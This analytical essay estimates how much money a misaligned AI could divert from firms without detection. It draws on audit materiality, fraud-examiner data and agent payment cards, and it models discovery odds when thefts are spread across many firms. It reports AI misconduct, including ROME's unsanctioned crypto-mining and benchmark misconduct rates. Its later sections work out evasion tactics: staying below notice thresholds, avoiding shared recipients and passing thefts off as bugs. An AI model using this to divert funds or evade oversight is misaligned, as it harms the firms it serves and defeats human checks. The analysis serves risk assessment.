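# Whether money an AI could divert unnoticed would help it gain power

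## The question, and how to put numbers on it

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. AI safety researchers have long worried that such a system would gather resources, since resources help with almost any aim, and money is the easiest resource to convert into others. Companies are giving AI systems a growing share of the work that involves handling money, and company accounts are never exact. Managers tolerate small losses, and auditors accept a margin of error. A misaligned AI with access to payments could in principle take money within that margin. Whether it could take enough to gain any power can mostly be calculated from ordinary facts, such as how auditors set their limits, how long thefts last and what computing costs.

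Diverted funds are money an AI moves to its own ends without permission. A granted budget is money or computing that people knowingly let an AI spend or direct for a stated purpose. For example, an employer might give an AI a granted budget to buy advertising. If the AI uses part of it to rent a server for itself, that part is diverted funds. The distinction matters because an AI that already directs a large granted budget has less reason to take a small sum in secret.

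### Why a misaligned AI might take money

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including one to acquire resources. These drives are tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagined a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting more of both. Since nothing in its goal counts against theft, Omohundro concluded that a goal as harmless as chess would give the robot reason to break into computers and rob banks.

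The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom's thesis, as quoted in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), is that some instrumental goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects that the second claim does not follow from the first. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Power could likewise be useful to an agent that does not pursue it, and an agent could pursue power without going so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad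 argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not show that agents would go that far.

The two positions are closer than they look. Omohundro's robot robs banks because it cares about nothing beyond its one goal, while Thorstad doesn't rob them because he cares about many other things. They disagree about whether AI systems will have other concerns like Thorstad's, and how strong those concerns will be. Thorstad admits that he may sometimes bend his scruples, and an AI that bent its own a little might skim small sums without being anywhere near willing to disempower people. So a petty theft by an AI would be poor evidence that it was seeking power.

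Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalised the thesis. His agent faces a tree of choices and chance events and always takes the branch with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value to the agent multiplied by its probability. To represent ignorance about the agent's aims, he draws those values at random, favouring no outcome in advance, and asks what most of the resulting agents would have reason to pursue. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that they would pursue power, but he also proves that in many situations the options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's aims. Taking money in secret looks like such a situation, because it opens some possibilities and, if people find out, closes others. The general argument therefore can't settle whether a given AI would do it. Tarsney expects the thesis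 to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and an invoicing assistant is far from having that chance.

Tests on actual models give mixed results. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the "fraud triangle" from criminology, which explains fraud by a pressure on the culprit, an opportunity and a rationalisation. For AI agents, it replaces the pressure with a threat to an instrumental goal, such as the loss of computing, data or permissions. It ran ten frontier models through 35 simulated office scenarios in seven industries, 25 times each, leaving each model to come across the threat and an opportunity for misconduct during its work. Misconduct rates differed by as much as 62 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved most, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. That spread is hard to reconcile with a drive that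 appears in every design, unless training has counteracted it in some models, which Omohundro's definition allows for. However, the scenarios were simulations, and the resources the paper lists are computing, data, access and influence, but not cash.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes a real case in which computing power was also diverted. During training, and without being told to, the agent used some of the processors assigned to it to mine cryptocurrency. Security alerts from their cloud provider alerted the developers to the problem. They first took it for an ordinary security incident, such as a break-in or a faulty setting, and traced it to the agent only after matching the times of the alerts with their training records. They regard the mining as a side effect of training by trial and error, and their account mentions no use that the agent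 had for the proceeds. The episode therefore shows an AI diverting something of value, but hardly shows one building up funds to gain power. It also shows that a loss can be discovered without accounting, since the developers found the mining through its network traffic before it showed up in any bill.

### What auditors tolerate and what people notice

Materiality is the size above which an error in a company's accounts could change the decisions of people who rely on them, such as investors and lenders. Auditors set it as a sum of money, commonly a percentage of a benchmark such as profit before tax or total assets. The FRC's *Determining materiality for small and medium-sized entities (SMEs)* (2026), a summary of discussions that the British audit regulator held with practitioners, equates materiality with how much misstatement those people will tolerate. Auditors also use the figure to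 help decide how many items to sample and which amounts they may leave untested. This is the basis for the idea that money could be diverted from a company unnoticed if the amount stayed below materiality.

That margin is narrower than it sounds, because errors can be material "individually or in aggregate", and a hundred small ones may together exceed the limit. Auditors therefore plan their work around a lower figure, called performance materiality, which allows for errors that nobody has found or corrected. The tolerance also depends on who reads the accounts. Participants in the FRC discussions noted that a small subsidiary whose main reader is a large parent company may have a higher materiality than a similar company standing alone, while a company close to breaching the terms of its loans may need a lower one.

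Auditors also set a lower reporting threshold, often about 5% of materiality. They need not report errors below it to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts.

Neither figure is much help in judging whether anyone inside the firm would miss the money. That depends on the notice threshold, the point at which someone in the firm would in practice notice a loss. No standard sets this threshold, and it is usually far below materiality. Suppose an invented company's auditors set materiality at $5 million, which would put its reporting threshold at about $250,000. The manager of a small department with $80,000 a year for software would probably still ask about an unexplained $10,000, although no investor would care and no auditor would need to mention it. Similarly, the auditors of the subsidiary with the distant parent may accept larger errors because the group is large, while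 the subsidiary's own manager still watches every line of a small budget. Assuming that an immaterial loss would go unnoticed therefore overstates what an AI could take, possibly by a wide margin.

### Three levels of aim

How much money counts as a lot depends on what it is for. The cheapest aim is survival (level one), which means keeping one copy of the AI running outside human control. That would be the smallest possible rogue deployment, meaning AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its main expense is computing, which customers rent by the GPU-hour (one hour's use of one AI processor). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls the underlying ability autonomous replication and divides it into making money to fund operations, acquiring computing, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to security measures. Money is only one of these parts, and a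 copy that could earn enough to cover its costs would not need diverted funds.

Expansion (level two) means thousands of copies working with human helpers, who do tasks that software cannot, either for pay or out of conviction. Computing costs grow with the number of copies, and the paid helpers' wages add to the total. Grey and Segerie add a selection effect, in which copies that make money more efficiently or better resist interference would displace those that do not, so a population that began with a modest sum might become better at raising more. An AI might also seize computing by breaking into other people's machines, which would take skill but reduce the money it needed.

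At level three, rivalry, the AI matches a leading AI company or a state. In the best-known accounts of how AI could reach this position, it doesn't buy its way there. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2023) described what he considered the most likely route to catastrophe. AI systems already run warehouses, factories and data centres, carry out most trades and manage most investment firms before anything bad happens. Other AI systems would oppose a single misbehaving AI or alert people to it, so the main danger is that many systems share the same flaw and turn together, each because it expects the others to. Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put the probability of such outcomes at "tens of percent" rather than "very likely". The AI systems in his scenario don't need to steal money, because people have handed over control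 of the economy piece by piece. At this level, diverted funds therefore matter only if they would add to what an AI could direct with permission.

### From the question to a formula

No published study answers the question directly. The nearest formal work is by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that each hand an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. The agent puts an amount b into an unauthorised task, leaving A − b for useful work, and chooses b to make the following sum as large as possible:

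m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit, m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after allowing for the risk of an economy-wide loss, and f(b) is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task, such as a high test score that conceals unfinished work. The agent diverts capacity until the reward from another unit would be no more than the profit given up. As agents divert more, the economy-wide loss becomes more likely and m falls, which further reduces the reward for honest work. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied relatively little diversion. However, his agents divert computing rather than cash, and they do so for a score that gives them no route to power. AI models' answers are also a weak basis for an estimate.

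An answer therefore has to come from evidence that people gathered for other purposes: audit rules, surveys of fraud, market prices and research on AI safety. One identity fits these pieces together:

**usable sum = number of firms × sum taken per firm per year × years before discovery × share that survives conversion**

The usable sum is what is left of diverted funds after discovery, freezing, fees and recovery.

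The number of firms includes only those where the AI has access to payments and diverts funds. It can be far smaller than the number of firms that use the AI, since many won't give it that access. Adding up the money across firms also assumes that the AI's copies pursue the same aim, much as Christiano's scenario assumes a shared flaw.

In practice, the notice threshold limits the sum taken per firm per year, and materiality is at most a much higher outer limit. Because this factor is a yearly rate, it has to include every transfer. A thousand payments that each look trivial may add up to a conspicuous total in the annual budget.

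The years before discovery run until someone finds the loss and stops it. Exposure is the discovery that an AI diverted the funds, and the loss of access that follows. It may come later than the discovery of the loss, because a firm might first blame a supplier or an employee, as ROME's developers first suspected an ordinary security incident. An AI can lose much more than the money through exposure, because it may also lose its granted budget and its position. Christiano made the related point that small misdeeds people would detect and penalise are simply mistakes for a system that cares about avoiding the penalty.

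The share that survives conversion is the fraction of diverted money that an AI can spend. After a payment leaves a firm, banks may freeze it, intermediaries take fees and the owner may recover it. Computing power that an AI diverts directly, as ROME did, needs no conversion, but the AI cannot save it for later because unused GPU-hours are lost.

Choosing values for the four factors that can all hold at the same time is harder than multiplying them. Taking more from each firm shortens the time before someone notices. Spreading to more firms gives more people the chance to notice, and one discovery may lead other firms to check their own books. A calculation that uses the most generous value for every factor will therefore describe a theft that could not happen. Errors also multiply, so if each factor is three times too high, the result is 81 times too high. The result is also only a total,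 but rent on processors is due every month, so a sum that looks sufficient over five years may arrive too slowly to keep even one copy running.

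## How much could leave one firm unnoticed

There is more evidence for the formula's second factor, the sum taken per firm per year, than for the other three. Auditors of large British-listed companies publish the materiality thresholds they use, fraud examiners have described thousands of thefts by employees, and courts have documented a few enormous ones. For large companies, the audit thresholds give by far the highest estimates, and the other evidence supports much lower ones.

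### Audit thresholds at real companies

The auditor's report in Standard Chartered's *Additional Financial information* (2026) shows how auditors use profit to set a threshold. The London-based bank reported $6,963 million in profit before tax for 2025. Its auditors, EY, added $842 million for items they did not expect to recur and set materiality at 5% of the resulting $7,805 million, or $390 million. They set performance materiality at half that, $195 million, and used figures between $19 million and $46 million for the individual parts of the group that they examined. They agreed with the audit committee to report every uncorrected difference above $20 million, which is about 5% of materiality.

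All these sums rise and fall with profit. A year earlier, EY had set materiality at $340 million and the reporting threshold at $17 million. Both then rose because the bank earned more, not because its staff became less watchful.

The auditors of the oil company Shell used even larger figures. For 2023 they set materiality at $2.0 billion and reported differences above $100 million, up from $1.2 billion and $60 million for 2022. They based these figures on adjusted pre-tax earnings, normalised over three years so that one unusual year would not distort the result. The 2023 figures are probably too high for Shell today, because its adjusted earnings have since fallen. They went from $23.7 billion in 2024 to $18.5 billion in 2025, according to Shell's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator.

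Auditors have considerable freedom to choose both the benchmark and the percentage. The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) compared the internal guidance of eight audit firms. For listed companies and others of public interest, seven set ranges between 3% and 10% of profit before tax, and the eighth allowed up to 5% with no minimum. In practice, 5% was the most common choice. Where profit is a poor guide, auditors may use revenue, usually at 0.5% to 2%, or net assets. In the FRC's example, materiality for a company with £500 million in net assets could range from £1 million to £25 million, depending on which firm audited it.

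The FRC's *Snapshot 2* (2023), a study of 396 audit reports issued in 2021, found that auditors most often set performance materiality at 75% of materiality or higher. EY's choice of 50% for Standard Chartered was therefore cautious. Its stated reasons included the bank's complexity and the likelihood of errors.

### Why the thresholds are ceilings and not allowances

If an AI could take everything up to the reporting threshold, Standard Chartered could lose nearly $20 million a year without its audit committee hearing about it. There are several obstacles to this, and most have little to do with auditors.

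The thresholds apply to errors that remain in the accounts after the company's own staff have checked them. Staff compare the firm's record of payments with the bank's (bank reconciliation). A $300 payment that appears in only one of the two stands out as clearly as a $3 million one. If the firm owed the missing money to a supplier, the supplier will ask for it. Managers also compare each month's spending with their budgets. These checks are done on single payments, supplier accounts and departments, so the profit of the whole group doesn't affect what they catch.

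Deliberate misstatements also count for more than mistakes of the same size. The FRC wrote that the needs and expectations of the accounts' users should override any percentage. EY committed to telling Standard Chartered's audit committee about differences below $20 million if their nature warranted it. In 1999, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission advised companies that even a small misstatement may be material if it conceals an unlawful transaction. An audit committee would probably care more about a $50,000 theft by a software agent than a $5 million mistake in valuing a loan.

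However, thefts larger than materiality can also go unnoticed. EY warned in its report on Standard Chartered that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, because fraud may involve forgery, false statements or collusion. At a small firm, materiality may be only tens of thousands of dollars, so a fairly ordinary theft can exceed it.

### What fraud examiners have found

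The best evidence on what people inside organisations fail to notice comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. The ACFE asked certified examiners to describe the largest occupational fraud (fraud by people against the organisation they work for) that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It received 2,402 usable answers from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000. The mean was $1,457,000, about 14 times as high, because of a few huge cases. A quarter of the cases cost $22,000 or less, and a quarter cost $600,000 or more. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

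| Victim's yearly revenue | Lower quartile of losses | Median loss | Upper quartile of losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 million | $20,000 | $100,000 | $444,000 | $1,001,000 |
| $50–499 million | $17,000 | $100,000 | $513,000 | $1,447,000 |
| $500–999 million | $25,000 | $110,000 | $731,000 | $2,525,000 |
| $1 billion or more | $30,000 | $145,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,773,000 |

The median loss hardly depends on the size of the victim. A company in the top group has at least 20 times the revenue of one in the bottom group, but its median loss was only 45% higher. Materiality grows roughly in proportion to profit. Losses probably grow more slowly because a thief usually works within one budget or a few supplier accounts, which do not grow as fast as the company. At a bank like Standard Chartered, the median theft from a large company would be about 1/2,700 of materiality.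 At a firm with $1 million in profit and materiality set at 5% of that, or $50,000, the median theft would be twice materiality. Materiality is therefore a poor guide to the notice threshold, because it is too high for large firms and too low for small ones.

The ACFE also calculated that the typical fraud cost $9,400 a month, which is about $113,000 a year. Frauds discovered within six months had a median loss of $40,000, or at least $80,000 a year. Those that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1,115,000, or at most $223,000 a year. That is 28 times the total loss but less than three times the yearly rate, so the longest frauds were expensive mainly because they went on for so long. As a first approximation, many organisations can lose about $100,000 a year for a year or more before anyone discovers it.

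The monthly loss also depended on the culprit's authority and on how many people took part. Frauds by ordinary employees cost $6,300 a month, while frauds by owners and executives cost $20,700. One person acting alone took $4,600 a month, and groups of three or more took $27,000. An AI agent that can prepare payments but cannot approve them resembles an employee acting alone. If one copy of a model prepares a payment and another copy approves it, the two may judge alike and the approval may not be an independent check, so the figure for groups may be the better guide.

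Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds. Internal auditors found 15%, management reviews 13% and external auditors 2%, although 83% of the victims had their accounts externally audited. Just over half the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers and vendors. Frauds ended sooner where the victim had stronger controls. Organisations that monitored their data for signs of fraud typically caught it after 9 months, compared with 16 months elsewhere. Those organisations may also be better run in other ways, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

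An AI might be harder to catch than these people in some respects. The ACFE found that 84% of culprits displayed at least one behavioural warning sign, such as an unusually close relationship with a supplier. Refusing to take holidays is among the signs that the ACFE links with the highest losses. A thief who goes away risks a colleague taking over the work and noticing the theft. An AI doesn't need holidays, and it has no personal spending, such as a new car, for colleagues to notice. On the other hand, firms can keep a complete, searchable record of what a software agent did, which they can't do with an employee. They also replace AI models often, and a new model may reveal the theft much as a colleague taking over would, provided that it doesn't share the old model's aims.

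### How far to trust the fraud figures

The ACFE's sample contains only discovered frauds where the examiner was reasonably sure who did it. An AI that wanted to keep the money it diverted would try to be among the missing cases. Including the frauds that were too small for anyone to notice would lower the median, and including the large, well-hidden ones would raise the upper end, but nobody knows how many there are of either kind.

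A second bias probably makes the median too high as a guide to ordinary theft. Each examiner described only the largest case of the past 21 months or so, and 29% of those surveyed had investigated more than 20 cases in the past two years. The means are biased in the opposite direction, because the ACFE replaced the most extreme 2.5% of losses at each end with less extreme values.

These biases matter less here than they would in an estimate of how common fraud is, because every case in the sample, even those that ended badly for the culprit, involved a period when money was leaving and nobody stopped it. That period typically lasted about a year.

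The study's best-known number is much weaker. The ACFE reports that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, but this is an estimate from the examiners it surveyed, not a measurement. The figure is hard to reconcile with the study's cases. A company with $1 billion in revenue would have to lose $50 million a year, which would take about 345 thefts of the median size for large companies, or 28 of the mean size. Frauds by outsiders would explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The ACFE then applies the 5% to gross world product to get a global loss of $5.5 trillion, although world product is not the same as the combined revenue of organisations. Using the 5% to estimate what an AI could take from a large company would give an answer hundreds of times too high.

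### The largest cases

Some thefts have far exceeded the usual range. Between 2013 and 2015, Google and Facebook paid more than $120 million on fake invoices in the name of a real Asian hardware manufacturer that both companies did business with. Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, pleaded guilty in New York in 2019 to his part in the scheme. Over the three years, the losses average at least $20 million per company per year. Both companies routinely paid this manufacturer millions of dollars, so the amounts alone gave nobody a reason to ask questions. How large a payment can be before someone notices depends heavily on what the firm normally pays the same recipient, which can be a great deal at a few very large firms.

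Rita Crundwell took less money but a far larger share. As comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, a town of about 16,000 people, she stole $53.7 million between 1990 and 2012, or about $2.5 million a year from a yearly budget of less than $10 million. Annual audits missed it. In 2011 a colleague covering for her during a long absence asked the bank for the town's statements and found an account she didn't recognise. Officials had known for years that money was short, but Crundwell had blamed late payments from the state. People can notice a loss and still fail to discover the theft if they trust the person who explains it. An AI that ran all the finances of a small organisation, and answered all the questions about them, would be in a similar position to Crundwell.

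The department store chain Macy's announced in 2024 that one employee had hidden about $151 million in delivery expenses over nearly three years. The employee made false accounting entries that understated delivery costs, but this was not theft, and Macy's found no sign that the entries had affected its payments to suppliers. The hidden sum was about 3.5% of the $4.36 billion in delivery expenses that the company recorded over the same period. The case shows that one line of a large company's accounts can be wrong by about $50 million a year for several years. A thief would also have had to move the cash out of the company and get past the people who check payments, as well as those who check the books.

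These cases are famous because they are rare. Even among victims in the ACFE's data with revenue above $1 billion, three quarters lost $1 million or less in total. The famous cases show what can happen when controls fail, but they are a poor basis for estimating a typical loss.

### What an AI agent can reach

Crundwell controlled nearly all of a town's money. Few AI agents have that much control, though they are beginning to get payment cards. Mercury, a financial technology company for start-ups, has added cards for AI agents, with budget controls and enforcement of expense rules (Bacudo, 2026, *Mercury launches Spend with employee & agent cards*). Agents previously had to use a human's card details (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*). A separate card should make it easier to see which purchases an agent made, and so lower the sum it could take unnoticed.

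Another payments company, Corpay, lets approved agents create virtual cards, which are card numbers without a physical card. According to *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* (Bacudo, 2026), the cards are for work such as purchasing, travel and advertising, and fall under the customer's existing payment controls. Ramp and Sunrate also offer agent cards. *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (PYMNTS, 2026) lists the main safeguards as spending limits, restrictions on which merchants an agent can pay, and approval policies.

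The industry has no standard dollar cap. Businesses set the limits, and can authorize anything from a single transaction to a recurring budget. The limit is the most an agent can take through the card. An agent with $5,000 a month could divert at most $60,000 a year, but it would have to buy nothing its employer wanted, and someone would soon notice. If it spent its full budget and diverted 2%, it would get $1,200 a year.

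A spending limit doesn't determine what an agent may buy or from whom. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to renew a contract with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper offer from a different seller, it stays within its limit but exceeds its authority. Restrictions on recipients therefore matter at least as much as the limit for preventing diversion. A misaligned AI may gain more from a small payment to an unapproved recipient than from a large one to the firm's usual electricity supplier.

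Bigger payments usually go by bank transfer, where firms often have stronger checks. In a survey of chief financial officers reported by PYMNTS, 57% required two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments, and the other 43% did not report such a rule. In a separate study, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments, which suggests that small payments get less attention. A second approver also protects the firm only if they know enough about the payment to refuse it, so someone who approves 200 payments in an afternoon may add little protection.

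Most firms still keep people closely involved in the work. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that fewer than one in three chief financial officers would let AI move money between budgets. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' use of AI falls sharply at weekends, much as their card spending does, and concluded that people still direct and supervise most of that use. This evidence is indirect because it measures how much text the models process, not how carefully anyone checks the payments they make. An agent could work only in office hours and still make purchases that nobody checks. But the weekend drop suggests that few companies have yet left AI agents to run their purchasing alone.

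### Estimates for three firms

The evidence allows rough estimates, for three invented firms, of how much a misaligned AI with access to payments might take in a year with a reasonable chance that nobody in the firm discovers the loss during that year. Each estimate is for the whole firm, because the sums taken by ten copies of an AI in the same accounts department would all count towards the same notice threshold. The small firm has $10 million in yearly revenue, the mid-sized one $300 million and the very large one $50 billion, and each earns 10% of its revenue as profit before tax. If materiality is set at 5% of that profit, it would be $50,000 for the small firm, $1.5 million for the mid-sized one and $250 million for the very large one.

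| Firm | Materiality | Low, per year | Middle, per year | High, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ($10 million revenue) | $50,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $250,000 |
| Mid-sized ($300 million) | $1.5 million | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Very large ($50 billion) | $250 million | $20,000 | $200,000 | $10 million |

The low figures are for an AI that can spend only through capped cards, with a person reviewing the purchases. They are based on yearly card budgets of $100,000, $250,000 and $1 million, and on the AI being able to divert 2% of the budget without anyone asking about it. Both the budgets and the 2% are guesses. Some firms already let AI direct far larger sums, and for them the low figure would rise in proportion unless the reviewers also became stricter.

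The middle figures assume that the AI can start ordinary supplier payments, as an accounts clerk does, and that people check some of them. They start from the ACFE's rate for a person acting alone, which is $4,600 a month, or about $55,000 a year. For the mid-sized firm, this is rounded down to $50,000 because examiners described their largest cases. At the small firm, $50,000 would be 5% of the year's profit and the owner would probably notice the loss, so the estimate drops to $20,000, the lower quartile of losses at firms of that size. The biggest companies' median loss is 45% higher than that of small ones, so the estimate for the very large firm adds 45% to the $55,000, giving about $80,000. An AI there could also draw on two or three separate budgets, which brings the total to about $200,000.

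Even taking the middle figures would carry a considerable risk of discovery, since only 44% of the ACFE's frauds lasted more than a year. An AI that wanted a 90% chance of lasting that long would have to take less, though the study doesn't show how much less. An AI that feared exposure more than it wanted the money might well stay close to the low figures or take nothing.

The high figures assume that controls have largely failed, either because the AI both starts and approves payments or because people approve whatever it proposes. For the small firm, the high figure is about $250,000 a year, based on the ACFE's rate for owners and executives. That would be a quarter of the firm's profit, and the loss could continue only if someone explained the shortage away, as Crundwell did. For the mid-sized firm, the figure is $513,000, the upper quartile of losses, all assumed to have been taken in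 one year. For the very large firm, it is $10 million, which is half the average yearly loss of Google and Facebook and a little below the reporting threshold of $12.5 million. It is also ten times the upper quartile for the ACFE's largest victims, so it is generous even for a firm with bad controls.

For most firms that use AI agents today, the amount that could leave unnoticed is probably between the low and middle figures, because agents work with payment cards and spending limits, and people still approve most large payments. The high figures would become more plausible if firms let AI approve payments as well as prepare them. They are also the most fragile estimates, since one employee who knows the suppliers and reads the payment list could reduce the amount to the middle figure or below.

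The very large firm has 5,000 times the revenue of the small one, but the middle estimate of how much could leave unnoticed is only ten times as high. An AI inside a huge company therefore gains little from the company's size unless it gets authority over huge payments.

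## What changes when the same AI works in many firms

An embezzler can usually steal from only one employer at a time. If clerks at two companies both steal, they are almost always strangers, so catching one doesn't help the police find the other. By contrast, thousands of firms can use the same AI model at once, and every copy has the same weights, the numbers that training produced. A flaw that leads one copy to divert money may therefore lead many others to do the same. Together they could take more than one copy could alone, but more people would also have a chance to discover the theft.

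### How alike the copies would be

Copies of the same model can behave differently across firms, because firms give their agents different instructions and permissions, and because the same model can respond differently to the same situation. If a misaligned model diverted money at 2% of the firms that gave it access to payments, it would need access at 25,000 firms to take money from 500.

Copies can behave alike without communicating, but they would find it hard to carry out a joint plan. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes tests of nine models in groups of four agents, two of which each held half of a computation. When all four could read and write the same data store, those two usually completed the computation together, succeeding in 49 of 50 trials in one version of the test and 47 of 50 in another, although nobody had told them to collaborate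 or that the store was shared. When each agent had a private store, they never succeeded. Copies at different firms are normally like the agents with private stores, since one company's agents can't read another's files.

The amount one copy can safely take depends on what the others are doing. If 5,000 copies each take a sum that would be safe for one copy alone, somebody will probably notice. The copies could reduce the risk if only a few of them stole, but without communicating they would have to choose those few at random. AI agents that receive the same inputs are bad at this kind of choice, according to *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026).

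The problem might also reach other models. An agent that buys for one firm may negotiate with its suppliers' agents, and *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that misaligned traits can spread between models through interaction alone. However, its experiments tracked changes in models' traits during games, which is far from showing that one purchasing agent could lead another to steal.

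### Multiplying one theft by 500

The median loss reported by the ACFE was $104,000. If a model took that much from each of 500 firms, it would have $52 million. At the mean loss of $1,457,000, it would have about $730 million. These totals cover the full duration of each theft, which was typically about a year.

The larger figure is arithmetically correct. The losses in 500 randomly chosen ACFE cases would add up to about $730 million on average. But most of that money would come from a small number of firms. Even if the 375 firms with the smallest losses each lost the most that the ACFE's quartiles allow, they would have lost only about $91 million in total. The other 125 firms would account for the remaining $640 million or so, an average of more than $5 million each.

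Few AI agents could take that much. Even owners and executives, who usually control far more than an AI agent does, caused a median loss of only $475,000. The ACFE's data also covers only frauds that investigators discovered, so $730 million is an estimate of what 500 detected thefts would cost, and is implausible as a total for thefts that nobody noticed.

The $52 million figure has the same weakness to a lesser degree. At the low estimate for a mid-sized firm, $5,000 a year, 500 firms would yield $2.5 million a year. At the middle estimate, $50,000 a year, they would yield $25 million.

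### The chance that no firm discovers it

Suppose each firm has a chance p of discovering the theft within a year, and that its chance doesn't depend on what happens at the other firms. One firm then misses the theft with probability 1 − p, and all N firms miss it with probability

(1 − p)^N

With 500 firms and p at 1%, the chance that nobody discovers anything is about 0.7%. With p at 0.1%, it is about 61%.

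| Firms | Total at $104,000 each | Chance of no discovery in a year, p = 1% | Chance of no discovery in a year, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.04 million | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | $5.2 million | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | $10.4 million | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | $52 million | 0.7% | 61% |
| 5,000 | $520 million | Almost zero | 0.7% |

As the AI steals from more firms, both the total it takes and its risk of discovery rise. To have a 90% chance of going undiscovered for a year at 500 firms, it would need p, the yearly chance that a given firm discovers the theft, to be about 0.02%, or one in 4,700. Stealing for more years raises the risk in the same way as stealing from more firms. If p is 0.1%, the chance that all 500 firms miss the theft for five years is only 8%.

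Both values of p are very low for thefts of $104,000. Victims discovered 56% of the frauds in the ACFE's data within a year. At that rate, the chance that even ten firms would all miss the theft is only 0.03%. The true rate for all thefts must be lower, because the data exclude undetected ones, but it would have to be far lower to reach 1%.

An AI could reduce p by taking less from each firm, but spreading the theft this way helps only if p falls by a larger proportion than the sum taken. Taking $104,000 from each of 50 firms, with p at 1%, brings in $5.2 million with a 61% chance of no discovery. Taking $10,400 from each of 500 firms, with p at 0.1%, brings in the same total with almost the same chance of no discovery. The risk may fall faster than the sum when each theft is below the firm's notice threshold.

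The formula also gives every firm the same chance of discovering the theft. Suppose instead that 490 of the 500 firms have a 0.1% chance and the other ten have a 20% chance. The chance that nobody discovers the theft then falls from 61% to about 7%. A few watchful firms can therefore protect the rest if they report what they find.

On the other hand, firms may share a blind spot, for example because they use the same monitoring software. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1% everywhere or 0.1% everywhere. The chance of no discovery is 0.7% in the first case and 61% in the second, so the overall chance is about 31%. Putting the average p, 0.55%, into the formula gives only 6%. When it is unclear how good the controls are, a large theft is therefore more likely to go unnoticed than the average value of p suggests.

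### What happens after the first discovery

If one firm catches an AI diverting money, the discovery could end the diversion at every firm that uses the same model, whereas catching a human embezzler doesn't stop thieves at other firms. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps records of what its agents do, it can search those records for similar payments at other customers. It can also withdraw the model, which stops every copy on its servers at once, including those that nobody has caught. It has much less power over a model that firms have downloaded and run on their own computers.

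The money can also link the cases. If copies at 500 firms all pay the same recipient, a bank or an investigator who looks into one payment may find the rest. Governments already look for such links in fraud by people. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint government warning on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, tells online job platforms to look for several accounts that use the same identity document or internet address. The copies could avoid a common recipient, but the $52 million would then be split into 500 sums of about $100,000, and no single copy could spend it all.

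The ACFE's figures allow a rough estimate of how much an AI could take before the first discovery. A third of the frauds were discovered within six months and 56% within a year, which fits a constant chance of discovery of about 7% a month. The typical fraud cost $9,400 a month. At those rates, an AI at one firm would take about $137,000 on average before it was discovered. An AI at 500 firms would take money 500 times as fast, but the first discovery would come 500 times sooner on average, so the average total taken by then would still be about $137,000. If the first discovery stopped the thefts at every firm at once, an AI would on average get no more from 500 firms than from one.

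This result doesn't depend on the exact discovery rate. If the true rate were a tenth as high, the average would be about $1.4 million, whether the AI worked in one firm or 500. Working in many firms is valuable because of the delay between the first discovery and the developer's response. In the first month, 500 copies would take up to $4.7 million, and about 33 firms would discover a theft. If nobody connected the cases for six months, the total would reach about $23 million, even though each theft would stop once the firm discovered it. After a year, the total would be about $38 million.

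The delay could be longer if firms keep thefts secret. Victims referred only 54% of the ACFE's cases to law enforcement, down from 69% in the 2008 edition of the study. Among those that made no referral, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. If only one discovery in ten reached the developer, a 1% chance of discovery at each firm would give the developer only a 0.1% chance of finding out through that firm. The AI would then have a 61% chance of going the year at 500 firms without the developer finding out. But firms have less reason to hide a theft by software. The most common reason for not going to the police, which 51% gave, was that internal discipline was enough, and a firm can't discipline a supplier's model. It would probably complain to the supplier and ask for its money back.

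A firm might also mistake the theft for a bug, since a payment to the wrong recipient looks much like a software error. This would protect the AI from exposure for a while, but the diversion might still end. Customers report bugs to the developer, and similar complaints from several of them would stand out. The developer might then stop the diversion with a routine fix, without learning that it was deliberate.

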